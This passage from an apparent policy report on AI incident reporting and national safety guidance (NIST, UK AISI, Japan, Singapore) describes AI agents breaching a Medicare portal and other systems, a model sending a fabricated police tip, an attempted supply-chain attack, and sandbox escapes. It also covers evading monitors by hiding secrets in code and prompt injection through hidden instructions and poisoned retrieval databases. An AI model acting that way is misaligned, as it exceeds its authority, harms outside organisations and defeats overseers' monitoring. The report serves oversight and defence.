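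This general duty falls on the organisation whose network is at risk. A British hospital in Services Australia's position could not have reported a breach it had not noticed, and the duty would have put no pressure on OpenAI to tell it sooner. The government seems to have recognised this gap. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament on 12 October that Britain must prepare for serious incidents in which AI systems act beyond their instructions, and announced a specialist capability for responding to them. Infosecurity Magazine reported that on the same day he promised amendments on "identifying and reporting on serious incidents and near misses".

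The government tabled an AI amendment a week later, on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that it is meant to help the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that secondary legislation and a consultation will follow. The details that decide whether a reporting duty works are therefore still to come. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. That breadth is a reasonable worry when so much is left to later rules, but a duty that stopped at the border would miss most frontier developers. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and four days later Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*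 (2026) still described the bill as proposed legislation.

### Eighty-four days in the Medicare case

The agent entered the Medicare portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of it in August and emailed the Australian government on 10 September, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) sets out. That makes 84 days. (The count takes the first date from American time and the second from Australian time. In either time zone alone it is 83.)

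The documents that the government tabled in November show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. OpenAI was therefore unaware of what its agent had done for up to 55 days, and then knew for at least 29 days without telling the agency.

A 72-hour deadline counted from the moment of access would have passed on 21 June, weeks before anyone at OpenAI knew about the breach, and no company can report a breach it hasn't discovered. If the 72 hours had started at discovery, the notice would have been due by 15 August, and OpenAI would have been 26 days late. With a limit of 15 days from discovery, it would have been 14 days late.

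Some rules count the reporting deadline only from when the company determines that a reportable incident has occurred. New York's does, according to the governor's summary of December 2025. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told Australian MPs the company had waited because "we wanted to understand more of the facts". Under a rule like New York's, a company still establishing facts on 9 September could have sent its email the next day and claimed to be on time. A rule can prevent this by counting from when the company reasonably suspects a reportable incident.

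The Frontier Model Forum has the opposite concern, that short deadlines do not leave time for thorough analysis. A two-stage report largely addresses this, because the first notice need only state that something happened. Kwon himself concluded that it is "better to inform even with partial information". According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, OpenAI says it now monitors training in real time, and it alerted the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours. That alert would meet a 72-hour limit but not a 24-hour one.

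A reporting deadline that runs from discovery also has a weakness, because it never starts if the developer doesn't look for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it reviewed old runs after the Hugging Face incident. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and nobody noticed for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May. Neal Swaelens, who runs Manifold Security, argues in Infosecurity Magazine that compulsory reporting will achieve little unless developers also have to monitor their agents. His company has an interest in the subject, but these delays support his argument.

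The reporting clock should also keep running after the developer sends its report, because the report may sit unread. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. It arrived at 2.42 a.m. on a Thursday, and staff found it in a daily sweep almost 36 hours later. That is well within the two or three business days in CISA's guide for vulnerability reports, but slow for news of a break-in. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. that day, five and a half days after the email. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September. Phoning a named official and using the word "breach" might have saved most of that time.

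### Should reporting be compulsory?

Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it. This is the main argument for compulsory reporting. A developer that keeps quiet about such an event will often get away with it, and a voluntary system receives reports mostly from the companies that are already the most careful. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, after a search that it said was costing over $500,000 a day, and a rival that had skipped such a search would look safer.

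Missing reports also hide patterns. SC Media's *One report, many missions* makes this point about ordinary cyber-attacks. One company may see odd logins, another may find malicious software and a third may lose a service, but only somebody with all three reports can recognise a single campaign. Suppose a faulty test environment lets agents out at ten organisations, and an authority needs two reports to spot the connection. If each organisation has a 10% chance of reporting, the authority gets enough reports only 26% of the time. If each has a 60% chance, it gets enough more than 99% of the time. Such shared faults do occur, as shown by the incidents that Irregular traced to a single evaluation scenario.

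The first objection to mandatory reporting is that legislators cannot yet define what must be reported. The usual cautionary example is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which requires American companies that run critical infrastructure to report a significant cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. These requirements take effect only after CISA finishes the detailed rules, which it proposed in 2024. Industry and Congress objected to how many companies the rules covered, and the final version was still "nearing completion" in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed the law there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident, and she expects the same problem with "critical safety incident".

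Cyber-attacks on power stations were fairly well understood in 2022, so rules for reporting AI incidents could easily take longer. But much of the delay came from trying to cover a huge range of companies. Only a handful of developers train frontier models, and a law could start with one kind of event, such as an agent's unauthorised entry into somebody else's system. A similarly narrow Senate bill would give the Pentagon's big AI suppliers 72 hours to report security incidents.

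Too many reports can be as unhelpful as too few. After Australia tightened its rules on telephone outages, the communications regulator began receiving a large number of notices every day, many of them duplicates or about small faults that affected nobody. Its chair told an inquiry into the failure of emergency calls that staff were looking for ways to spot "red flags" without "trawling through multiple emails every day" (iTnews, *ACMA altering outage data handling as public register nears*, 2025).

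AI agents could generate far more incident reports than telephone networks. If every serious flag were reportable, a company whose agents handled a million tasks a day would file about 630 reports daily, assuming GPT-6 Astra's flag rate in OpenAI's replay of engineering work. Near-misses would add more, and they are the hardest events to define. A sensible reporting duty would therefore cover breaches that reach outsiders, and leave most near-misses to voluntary reports or a periodic summary.

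### Protecting those who report

The remaining objection is fear of liability, which a duty to report may not overcome on its own. Suppose Larch's developer discovers a breach that outsiders have a 10% chance of finding. Reporting it would expose the company to £2 million in claims, and the fine for concealment is £5 million. Staying silent would cost an average of £500,000 in fines, so a company that cares only about money would not report the breach. A government could raise the fine above £20 million, use audits to increase the chance of detection, or reduce the cost of reporting honestly.

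*Protected reporting*, which the Australian committee recommended for some compulsory reports, takes the last of these approaches by ruling out penalties based on the report itself. Regulators still need to be free to investigate independently, because companies would have less reason to prevent breaches if reporting one removed their liability. The clinic whose files Larch read should still be able to use its own logs to claim for its losses.

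The protection must also still apply when one agency passes the report to another. A commentator in SC Media wants an American company to file once with CISA, which would share the report with other agencies under the original protections. Otherwise a company might report an incident to one agency and face legal action from another. Australia is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome such a regime. Its support is useful because it has the most to disclose, though it may object to the penalties.

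Individual researchers also need legal protection, because testing a safeguard may technically break an anti-hacking law. CISA and its allies therefore advise suppliers to promise in writing that good-faith testing is authorised. They also advise against blanket non-disclosure agreements, which would let a supplier suppress the findings.

An employee who discloses an unreported breach takes a bigger risk than either the company or the researcher. OpenAI's June proposal for a federal law would protect whistleblowers, but Khan notes that this protection depends on the term "severe risk", which the proposal does not define. An engineer who had found the Medicare entry in OpenAI's records on 12 August would have had to guess whether a portal of health statistics qualified, and could have lost their job if they guessed wrong.

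## Guidance published by the United States and the United Kingdom

To get official advice on thresholds, tests, access, agents and incidents, the company behind Larch has to combine about nine American and British documents, all voluntary. Agencies wrote some for the companies that train frontier models and others for any business that runs an AI system.

### NIST AI 800-1 and its focus on misuse

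The broadest American document is NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, published a second draft for public comment in January 2025. The draft is mainly for companies that build a model from scratch, because they know the most about it and control its first release. A shorter part advises eight other groups, including cloud providers, app stores and members of the public.

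NIST defines a *dual-use foundation model* as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model also counts if somebody could easily modify it to do so, and adding safeguards does not exempt it. Larch would therefore qualify even if it refused every dangerous request. A small model that handles only protein data would not qualify, although NIST acknowledges that people can misuse such models too.

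NIST's draft guideline covers only deliberate misuse, such as building weapons, attacking computer systems or making sexual images of children, and excludes accidents. It would apply if a criminal used a model to attack a hospital, but not if the model did so unprompted. This fits awkwardly with NIST's own definition, which gives the ability to evade human control through deception as an example of a dangerous capability. The guideline covers a model with that ability, but only for the harm that people do with it.

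### Seven objectives, applied to Larch

NIST sets seven objectives. For each, it suggests several practices and the records that would show whether a company had followed them. A company can use other methods if it keeps similar records and explains why its methods work at least as well.

| Objective | One practice under it | What Larch's developer would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify potential misuse | Write *threat profiles* before training | List who might attack a hospital, each step of the attack, and the steps where Larch could help |
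| 2. Plan to manage the risk | Match each expected capability to safeguards | Plan a filter for network attacks, and decide what to do if it proves too weak |
| 3. Prevent unauthorised access, if necessary | Assess how likely theft is | Hire a team to try to copy Larch's weights |
| 4. Measure the risk | Red-team the safeguards | Give hired attackers at least as much information as a criminal would have |
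| 5. Reduce the risk before deployment | Change or delay a deployment if the remaining risk is too high | Offer Larch to a few hospitals' security teams first |
| 6. Monitor and respond | Give outside researchers a *safe harbor* | Promise not to sue or ban a researcher who reports a jailbreak in good faith |
| 7. Disclose how it manages the risk | Publish regular transparency reports | Release test methods and results with each major version |

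The first objective requires a forecast, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. NIST suggests studying *proxy models*, similar models already in use, and collecting evidence of how people have misused them. This works well while progress is steady, but UK AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber task lengths from eight months to 4.7, so a forecast based on last year's models could have been far too low. When a forecast is uncertain, NIST suggests testing more often during development and preparing stronger safeguards.

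Red-team testers often cannot attempt the real harm, so they use a stand-in, such as a replica hospital network. NIST recommends that the stand-in be at least as easy to attack as the real target. If skilled testers fail at something easier, criminals with similar resources would probably fail at the real thing, but the testers' failure is much less reassuring if the replica has better defences than most hospitals. NIST also advises developers to compensate when testers have less time or expertise than the attackers they imitate, for example by giving them extra access to the model or by splitting the task into parts.

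NIST also suggests a *margin of safety* in case the real risk is higher than the measured one. Larch's estimated harm is £16 million a year, so it would exceed the £20 million limit if the true figure were more than a quarter higher. The filter would have to stop 97.5% of attackers, not 90%, to keep harm within the limit on the testers' most pessimistic estimate. NIST recommends a larger margin for severe or uncertain risks but does not suggest a size.

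NIST's guidance also lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable. A developer records why a deployment's risks fell within its own "risk tolerances", and NIST expects those tolerances to change for reasons such as an increase in expected benefits. The guidance does not specify whose benefits count. A developer could reason that a more useful Larch justifies more risk, even if the hospitals that bear the risk gain little.

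### Evidence on two of NIST's suggested safeguards

An appendix to the draft lists example safeguards and warns that their effectiveness varies widely. One safeguard is to filter dangerous material, such as certain biological sequences, out of the training data. On 26 October 2026 AISI published a test of this method on open-weight protein models. The filtering worked and was selective, but fine-tuning, or further training on new data, might undo it.

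Another suggestion is to limit who may use a risky model. The same day, AISI published a study of whether coding agents could re-create biological AI tools from limited published information. If they can, someone denied access to a tool might build a substitute from the scientific paper describing it. Developers would then need to control what they publish as well as who has an account.

### What commentators wanted, and the draft's status

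Schuett and colleagues object to deciding a release by comparing a risk estimate with a threshold. This is directly relevant to NIST's advice that companies record why a risk was within tolerance. The second objective in NIST's draft already contains part of a better approach, since it ties safeguards to capabilities.

The Institute for Security and Technology asked for AI models to be counted as possible insider threats. This would also change the draft, whose example of an insider is an individual who behaves maliciously or helps an outside attacker. The incidents of 2026 strengthened the case for this request.

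The January 2025 text is formally still a draft, so a supplier that promises to follow NIST AI 800-1 should specify which version it means. NIST based the draft partly on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The draft also cited the National AI Initiative Act, which an executive order cannot repeal, so the revocation removed only part of the draft's legal basis.

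American agencies turned to narrower subjects in 2026. NIST AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks, the joint guidance from May covers agents, and the practices from October cover incidents in training and testing.

### Britain's guidance from 2023 to 2025

The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* on 27 October 2023, a few days before the summit at Bletchley Park. Ministers had encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies before the summit, and the paper described what those policies could contain. Its nine processes included model evaluation, protection of model weights and ways to identify AI-generated material.

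Its section on *responsible capability scaling* advised developers to assess risks before building or deploying a model, set risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards at each threshold, and be ready to pause if those safeguards were not in place. It also warned that a dangerous model could do harm without any public release, through theft, a leak or internal use. Britain had therefore identified this risk almost three years before the incidents of summer 2026.

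In November 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* with agencies from 16 other countries. The guidelines are for any organisation that provides an AI system, including one that builds on somebody else's model. They cover design, development, deployment and operation. If an AI component can trigger actions such as changing files, the provider should restrict those actions. An agent that processes invoices would need the same kind of restriction on making payments.

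The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology built on this work in its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025. The code has 13 principles and covers one more stage, the end of a system's life, when its owner has to dispose of data and models securely. It is voluntary, but like a technical standard it uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. One requirement is that an AI system be given only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function.

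The UK government took the code to ETSI, a European standards body, which published a technical specification based on it in April 2025. By January 2026, ETSI had turned the specification into a European Standard, EN 304 223. The change matters to buyers because national standards bodies across Europe vote on a European Standard, unlike a technical specification, and then adopt it as their own. A hospital in France or the UK can put the standard in a contract without drafting its own security rules.

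The code covers protecting AI systems from attackers. UK AISI's principles for evaluating safeguards, published on 4 February 2025, cover people who misuse a working system. They divide the work into five steps, in which the developer states what the safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to keep checking them after release, and justifies its conclusion that all this is enough.

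For Larch, the first step might be to require that an unskilled criminal cannot get useful help with an attack on a hospital. The developer would then describe the filter and account checks and hire attackers to test them. Writing the requirement first stops the developer from choosing a goal that its filter already meets. But the developer still chooses the requirement, and if it is weak, the report would be convincing even though the protection was inadequate.

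In May 2025 UK AISI added an example safety case that connects red-team results to risk. A developer estimates how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards and how many people that effort would deter. Suppose hired attackers need 100 hours to reliably bypass Larch's filter, and a criminal could buy that skill for £60 an hour. The bypass would cost £6,000, which would put off many amateurs. If somebody publishes a trick that cuts the work to five hours, the cost falls to £300, and the developer has to repair the filter or restrict access quickly, even though Larch itself has not changed.

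### Technical best practice for development

On 12 October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which covers how developers build models. The paper followed the prime minister's promise at the United Nations on 22 September that Britain would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency.

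The institute believes that AI capabilities have advanced faster than several of the practices developers use to manage risk and oversee their systems. It is especially concerned that risks now emerge during development.

The events of the summer support that concern. The Hugging Face attack, the Medicare breach and UK AISI's July incident all happened during testing or internal use, so even a perfect decision about public release would not have prevented any of them.

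The institute wants new technical practices and controls for this stage, and it can draw on its own research. In March 2026 AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which it describes as the first benchmark for systematically testing whether agents can break out of their *sandboxes*, the sealed environments in which developers run them. A developer could run the benchmark on each new version of Larch before relying on the same kind of sandbox to contain it. The test would need a second barrier around it in case that version escapes.

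Monitoring is another weak point. In July the institute published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors that frontier companies use on their own models, and identified problems that remain open. A monitor may catch an agent that copies a password in plain view but miss one that hides the password inside ordinary code. Only a test in which someone tries to evade the monitor would reveal this weakness. In a report that May, the institute had also examined how oversight could deteriorate as AI systems improve. For instance, a developer that relies on reading Larch's reasoning would lose much of its protection if people could no longer follow the reasoning a later version wrote.

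UK AISI can also learn from a failure in its own testing. On 1 October it described the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained, and on 23 October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack on real targets. Three months after the incident, a specialist government team with three years' experience had not finished securing its own tests, so smaller developers and testing firms are unlikely to be far ahead.

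The post creates no duties. The AI Security Institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and wants to contribute its expertise to an industry-wide effort. The Institute hopes to work with developers and others to establish best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. The post names CAISSI among the technical authorities the Institute has worked with.

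Outsiders see little of how a company trains a frontier model, so an institute that wrote the practices without developers' help would probably get details wrong. Developers may also speak more openly about failures to a body that cannot punish them. UK AISI's advice has some weight without legal backing because, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, it has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release.

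The main problem with this approach is speed. The code of practice took about a year to become a European Standard, and it drew on decades of experience in ordinary computer security. Practices for training frontier models have no such history. If models improve at the pace UK AISI estimated in February, the cyber tasks they can handle will become nearly six times as long in the year it takes to agree a standard. The companies that know enough to write the practices also have an interest in keeping them cheap to follow, and any developer can decline to follow them.

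Narayan, the AI minister, was blunter in a speech the same day. Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026) quotes him telling developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." He also promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Tech.eu reported that the government was then only exploring changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but the government tabled its AI amendment a week later.

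The minister's rule is clearer than anything in the institute's post, but it applies at release, and the institute is worried about an earlier stage. A developer could obey the rule and still let an agent escape during training. The government has begun separate work on that problem. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, UK AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture and digital department will develop ways to respond to and contain incidents involving agents.

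A British developer that wants detailed instructions now can use the American practices published four days later. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that companies that deploy agents can apply them too. According to The Vanguard USA, the American agencies want developers to test their own controls by attacking them, using both people and AI systems, before relying on them. The agencies advise using AI systems for this only where a stray action could not harm a critical system. UK AISI's July incident justifies this precaution.

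### Where the guidance stops

UK AISI and developers still have to turn the October post into agreed practices. The table compares the more specific advice that the two countries had already issued, alone or with allies.

| Document | Acceptable risk | Testing | Access | Agent limits | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK emerging processes, 2023 | Developer sets thresholds in advance | Evaluations and red-teaming | Security of weights, monitoring of misuse | No separate process | Sharing information with government, handling reports of vulnerabilities |
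| Joint secure development guidelines, 2023 | Provider assesses threats | Security tests before release | Protection of models and infrastructure | Restrict what the system can trigger | Incident plans and shared lessons |
| NIST AI 800-1, 2025 draft | Developer's own tolerance | Capabilities and safeguards | Weights, staff, users and staged release | No separate practice | Developer defines which misuse to report |
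| UK code of practice, 2025 | Company assesses and manages risks | Security tests before release | Control of systems and data | Only the permissions needed | Support for affected users |
| UK AISI safeguard principles, 2025 | Developer states the requirement | Safeguards against misuse | Only as one kind of safeguard | Not covered | Further checks after release |
| NIST AI 800-2, 2026 draft | Not covered | Automated benchmarks | Not covered | Not covered | Test results only |
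| Joint guidance on agents, May 2026 | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only | Warns of gaps in current methods | Identity and permissions for each agent | More than 100 practices | No plan for outside victims |
| US key practices, October 2026 | Senior leaders must be satisfied | Controls and monitors | Weights and networks during training and testing | Allowlists, single-use machines and shutdown | Victims, agencies and the public, with no fixed deadline |

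The documents are most detailed about methods, such as how to attack a filter, restrict an agent or preserve a log. They are weakest on decisions that require choosing a number or overruling a company. None specifies how much harm would rule out a release or how soon a victim must be told. The May guidance comes closest to setting a limit on risk by advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks, but each organisation decides what counts as low-risk.

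The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found similar gaps in Britain, which it says also lacks definitions of acceptable harm and compulsory incident reporting. It recommends combining several approaches, including targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention.

A lack of legal power explains only some of these gaps. An agency needs a statute to stop a release, but it could recommend that developers notify victims within 72 hours, as CISA and its allies already suggest a time limit for acknowledging vulnerability reports. NIST could also publish a worked example of an intolerable risk without requiring anyone to adopt it. Agencies may have avoided specific figures because the evidence is limited or because companies would object. As a result, two developers could follow every document in the table, get identical test results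 for Larch, and reach opposite decisions about releasing it.

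## Guidance published by Japan, Singapore and other countries

American and British agencies wrote much of their guidance for companies that train frontier models, and few other countries have such companies. A Japanese manufacturer or a Singaporean bank is more likely to rent a model from a foreign developer, connect it to its own records and give it to staff or customers. Such a firm cannot inspect the model's training, but it decides which documents the model reads, which tools it uses and how quickly somebody can switch it off. Most of the Japanese and Singaporean advice is about these decisions.

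Japan's AI Safety Institute follows directives from the Cabinet Office and other ministries. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) puts its staff at about 30, compared with about 200 at UK AISI. The report defines AI safety broadly, to include fairness, privacy and transparency as well as security. The British government ruled out a focus on bias when it renamed its institute, so the two institutes could test the same chatbot for different faults.

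Companies face no fine for ignoring the Japanese guides. According to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026), only one of the 28 articles in Japan's AI law effectively applies to companies, and the law contains no penalties. The firm still warns clients against doing nothing, because official guidelines cover what the law leaves out and the cabinet promised in July 2026 to keep the law under review.

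### What Japanese firms should test

The Japan AI Safety Institute first published its main guide on testing in September 2024 and released version 1.20 on 7 July 2026. A summary of the new version, the institute's *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026), lists ten "evaluation perspectives", or headings under which a firm checks its system: harmful output, false information and manipulation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security, explainability, robustness, data quality and verifiability.

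In July the institute added a heading for agents, "observation and control", which has two perspectives. To find what was missing, its researchers sorted more than 200 descriptions of risks from 34 publications by the part of the agent involved and by their impact. The table applies some of the new questions to the bakery's invoice agent.

| Perspective | Question for an agent | What the bakery would check |
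|---|---|---|
| Security | Can it reach only the information and tools it needs? | It can read invoices but not the payroll |
| Explainability | Can staff see a goal change, a fact drop out or an invented fact creep in between steps? | The amount on the invoice matches the amount at every later step |
| Robustness | Do its answers stay consistent over several exchanges with other agents? | A supplier's agent that asks the same question three times gets one answer |
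| Autonomous behaviour (new) | Can staff observe and control tasks they have listed in advance as high-risk? | An attempt to delete a file or gain new permissions raises an alarm and waits |
| Interaction with the outside environment (new) | Does it avoid sending harmful requests or leaking information? | It does not email one supplier's prices to another |

A weakness of the question on autonomous behaviour is that it relies on the firm to list the dangerous tasks beforehand. Nobody at OpenAI would have listed "run commands on an Australian health portal" for an agent researching medical spending. An allowlist of permitted actions does not require anyone to foresee such tasks.

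Some useful items date from the March 2025 edition, which dealt with images. A picture and a caption may each be harmless but produce a harmful answer together. A defence that catches a malicious instruction in typed text may miss the same words inside a picture. The bakery receives scanned invoices, so it should test the fraudster's hidden instruction both as text and as a scan.

The guide covers direct effects on users and on the systems an agent interacts with, but largely excludes wider effects on society. A tester would check whether Larch gives out instructions for attacking a hospital, but would not estimate the resulting harm to hospitals. This limit is reasonable for a firm that deploys someone else's model, because the developer has far better information about misuse across all its customers.

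The institute found no agent-specific risks under data quality or verifiability, so it added no questions there. This reflects the content of the 34 publications more than the risks of agents. The institute itself had warned in January that after an agent goes wrong, it can be hard to tell which step contained the error, which is surely a verification problem. The new explainability question covers part of it.

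Managers at the firm that builds or supplies the system normally do the evaluation, and the institute wants them to repeat it during development and use. The institute also recommends outside testers when a firm needs an independent view.

### Attacking the whole application

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) sets out 15 steps for a firm to test its own AI system by attacking it. In steps 1 to 5, the firm decides to form a team, secures funding, plans the work, prepares a test environment and confirms whom to alert if something goes wrong. Steps 6 to 10 cover carrying out and recording the attacks, and steps 11 to 15 cover analysing the results, reporting them, fixing the problems and later checking the fixes.

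Suppose a retailer's call-centre assistant looks up each answer in a database of common questions before it replies to a customer, a design called *retrieval-augmented generation*. In step 6 the team maps the system, decides what to protect, and considers an attack in which someone adds a false promise of free returns to the database. In step 7 it chooses where the testers start, perhaps with the account of an employee who can edit the answers. In step 8 the testers first try individual prompts, and then attack the complete system using a falsified entry in a copy of the database.

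The order matters because the fault is in the database, so the model could pass every prompt test and the assistant would still promise free returns. A retailer that relied on the developer's own test results would never check the database. The institute ran a red-team exercise on a real system of this type and used it to write detailed procedures and sample reports.

Testers may also find a weakness that does no immediate harm, such as a way to learn how the system works internally. The institute wants firms to fix these too, because an attacker can use one as a step towards a more serious attack, as CAISI's testers did with ChatGPT Agent.

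The current edition of this guide dates from March 2025, 15 months before the institute added its questions on agents, so a firm that wants to red-team an agent will probably have to design some of the attacks itself. Firms without specialists can at least start with a free testing tool and dataset, which the institute released in September 2025 after finding that a lack of expertise was hindering evaluations.

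### AI-IRS on one bad night at a warehouse

Testing cannot cover everything an agent will meet, and the Japan AI Safety Institute assumes that incidents will happen. Its *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) sets out two criteria for handling them. *Observability* is how far an operator can monitor the grounds for a system's decisions, its internal state and its data flow. *Controllability* is how far the operator can limit the effects of the system's behaviour without stopping more than necessary.

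In one of the institute's hypothetical scenarios, a manufacturer uses an agent to plan production and order shipments. The agent reads an external report containing a hidden instruction and, at night, orders a shipment that nobody authorised. The severity of the incident depends on the two criteria.

| Can staff see the cause? | Can staff contain it? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The goods leave, and nobody can explain why |
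| Yes | No | Staff see the false order and the report behind it, but cannot stop the lorry |
| No | Yes | Staff shut down the whole agent, and every shipment waits |
| Yes | Yes | Staff block the false order and the report, and the other shipments leave |

The third row is easy to overlook when an agent already has an off switch, but better records make that switch cheaper to use. Suppose the agent places 1,200 orders a night, of which 30 draw on outside reports, and each delayed order costs £40. If staff can trace a false order to a report, they need to hold only those 30 orders. Otherwise they have to hold all 1,200, which costs an extra £46,800. Staff who know that a shutdown will be cheap are also less likely to hesitate.

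The manufacturer may not be able to work out afterwards what the agent did overnight, because the documents, the agent's memory and the outside services it calls may all have changed by morning, even if Larch's weights have not. The agent therefore has to record, as it works, which report it read, which services it called and what it wrote to memory. The institute also wants separate controls over outside calls, individual modules and memory, so that staff can cut off the report reader and leave the rest running. Firms need to ask for both the records and the controls before they buy, since adding them to a finished agent is much harder.

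Renting the agent makes the task harder. In the scenario, one company developed the model, another supplied the agent, and a third, the manufacturer, used it. The developer said its model was normal, the supplier mentioned an unexpected command, and neither answer helped the manufacturer. The institute therefore supports a *software bill of materials* for AI, a machine-readable list of a system's models, datasets and other components, which a G7 working group has proposed. With such a list, a firm could quickly check whether it uses a component that failed elsewhere. The institute acknowledges that the list would not show what the agent did, so the manufacturer also needs the logs.

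#### How much of the response to automate

The institute's boldest proposal is an "AI as an Incident Judge", which would infer the cause of an incident, choose the smallest part to stop and learn from each case. In one scenario, the automated response finishes before anyone steps in. The speed is an advantage because a lorry in the scenario may leave within minutes.

But the hidden instruction that misled the agent could also mislead the judge, so a Japanese firm would be wise to use the human checks and separate model family that the American practices of October 2026 recommend. Stopping only the smallest part also depends on the judge finding the right one. If it is correct nine times in ten, one incident in ten continues. A manufacturer might accept that for wrong shipments, but if an agent is breaking into other people's computers, staff should stop everything first and restore each part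 once they have cleared it.

The scenarios illustrate AI-IRS but do not test it, and the institute expects to publish implementation guides later. *AI-IRS*, Nimura's (2026) slides for NIST's May workshop, proposes recreating a real incident as a practical test. The manufacturer could feed the doctored report to a copy of its agent and see whether the alarm sounds, how long that takes and what stops. An organisation also needs staff available to respond at night, but Nimura notes that AI-IRS does not specifically describe how to evaluate the organisation's readiness, as opposed to the system's.

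#### A wider definition of an incident

The institute's definition of an AI incident is broader than the American "control incident". It covers any behaviour that departs unexpectedly from ethical norms or safety standards and goes beyond what society or the organisation will tolerate, regardless of who instructed the agent. It therefore includes the warehouse shipment, which the American definition excludes because an attacker supplied the instruction.

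The institute also expects staff to treat many of these events as ordinary cyber incidents at first and discover the AI's part in them later, as usually happens in an investigation. But what counts as "beyond what the organisation will tolerate" varies between organisations. One retailer may record every false promise of free returns while another records none, so a ministry would learn little from adding up their figures.

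#### Who pays for the agent's mistake

Deployers also need to know whether an agent's action binds them. The institute discusses the Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national legislation from the United Nations' trade law commission. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the Model Law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The other party cannot rely on the action if this person did not reasonably expect it and the other party knew or should have known that.

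If the bakery's agent orders 10,000 sacks of flour, a miller who has delivered 100 a month for years should suspect an error. An order for 130 sacks would be much harder to cancel. The institute worries that responsibility will fall too heavily on users, because AI is known to be unpredictable and a user can hardly claim to be surprised. Good logs would help the bakery show what caused the order and who could have stopped it.

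### Singapore's advice for system owners

In Singapore, the Cyber Security Agency covers protecting AI systems from attack, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) covers using them responsibly. The bakery would consult the security agency's documents about a line hidden by a fraudster, and IMDA's framework about a bill that its agent misreads.

Singapore's cybersecurity agency published its *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* in October 2024. The guidelines state principles for system owners, and a companion guide published with them lists practical measures owners may consider. Alston & Bird's *Singapore Cybersecurity Agency Publishes Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* reports that the agency wants AI to be secure "by design and by default" and asks owners to secure the system throughout its life instead of hardening only the model.

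For the bakery, security by default would mean an invoice agent that cannot pay anyone until somebody gives it permission. A whole-life approach would start before the purchase, when the bakery would ask the supplier about past breaches. During setup, the bakery would close any connections the agent does not need. Once the agent was running, staff would watch its logs and install patches. When the contract ended, they would cancel the agent's keys and delete the invoices it had stored, which is easy to forget because nobody is using the system by then.

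To cover agents, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore wrote an addendum to both documents, *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), and put it out for public consultation. In a discussion paper also called *Securing Agentic AI*, the agency and the research group FAR.AI argue that conventional controls are necessary for agents but not sufficient. For example, an agent that pays the false invoice that matches a real order does only what its account allows. The paper also identifies open problems that need further investment.

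IMDA's framework for agents covers more than security. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the digital ministry (MDDI), describes it as guidance for organisations on deploying agents responsibly, with technical and non-technical measures. The minister, Josephine Teo, launched it at Davos on 22 January, and her ministry called it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for enterprises. It extends Singapore's 2020 governance framework.

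IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reached version 1.5 on 20 May, less than four months after its launch, and IMDA updated it again 16 days later. Quick revisions are useful when agents change every few months, but a bank that writes the framework into a supplier's contract should name the version, as it should with NIST's drafts.

Singapore's AI Verify Foundation develops Project Moonshot, an open-source tool for evaluating applications that use language models. A Singaporean catalogue of evaluations classifies the available tests and recommends how to run them. The Japanese institute drew on both for its own guide. Singapore also holds an international red-teaming challenge, and the Japanese team brought private security firms to it in January 2026.

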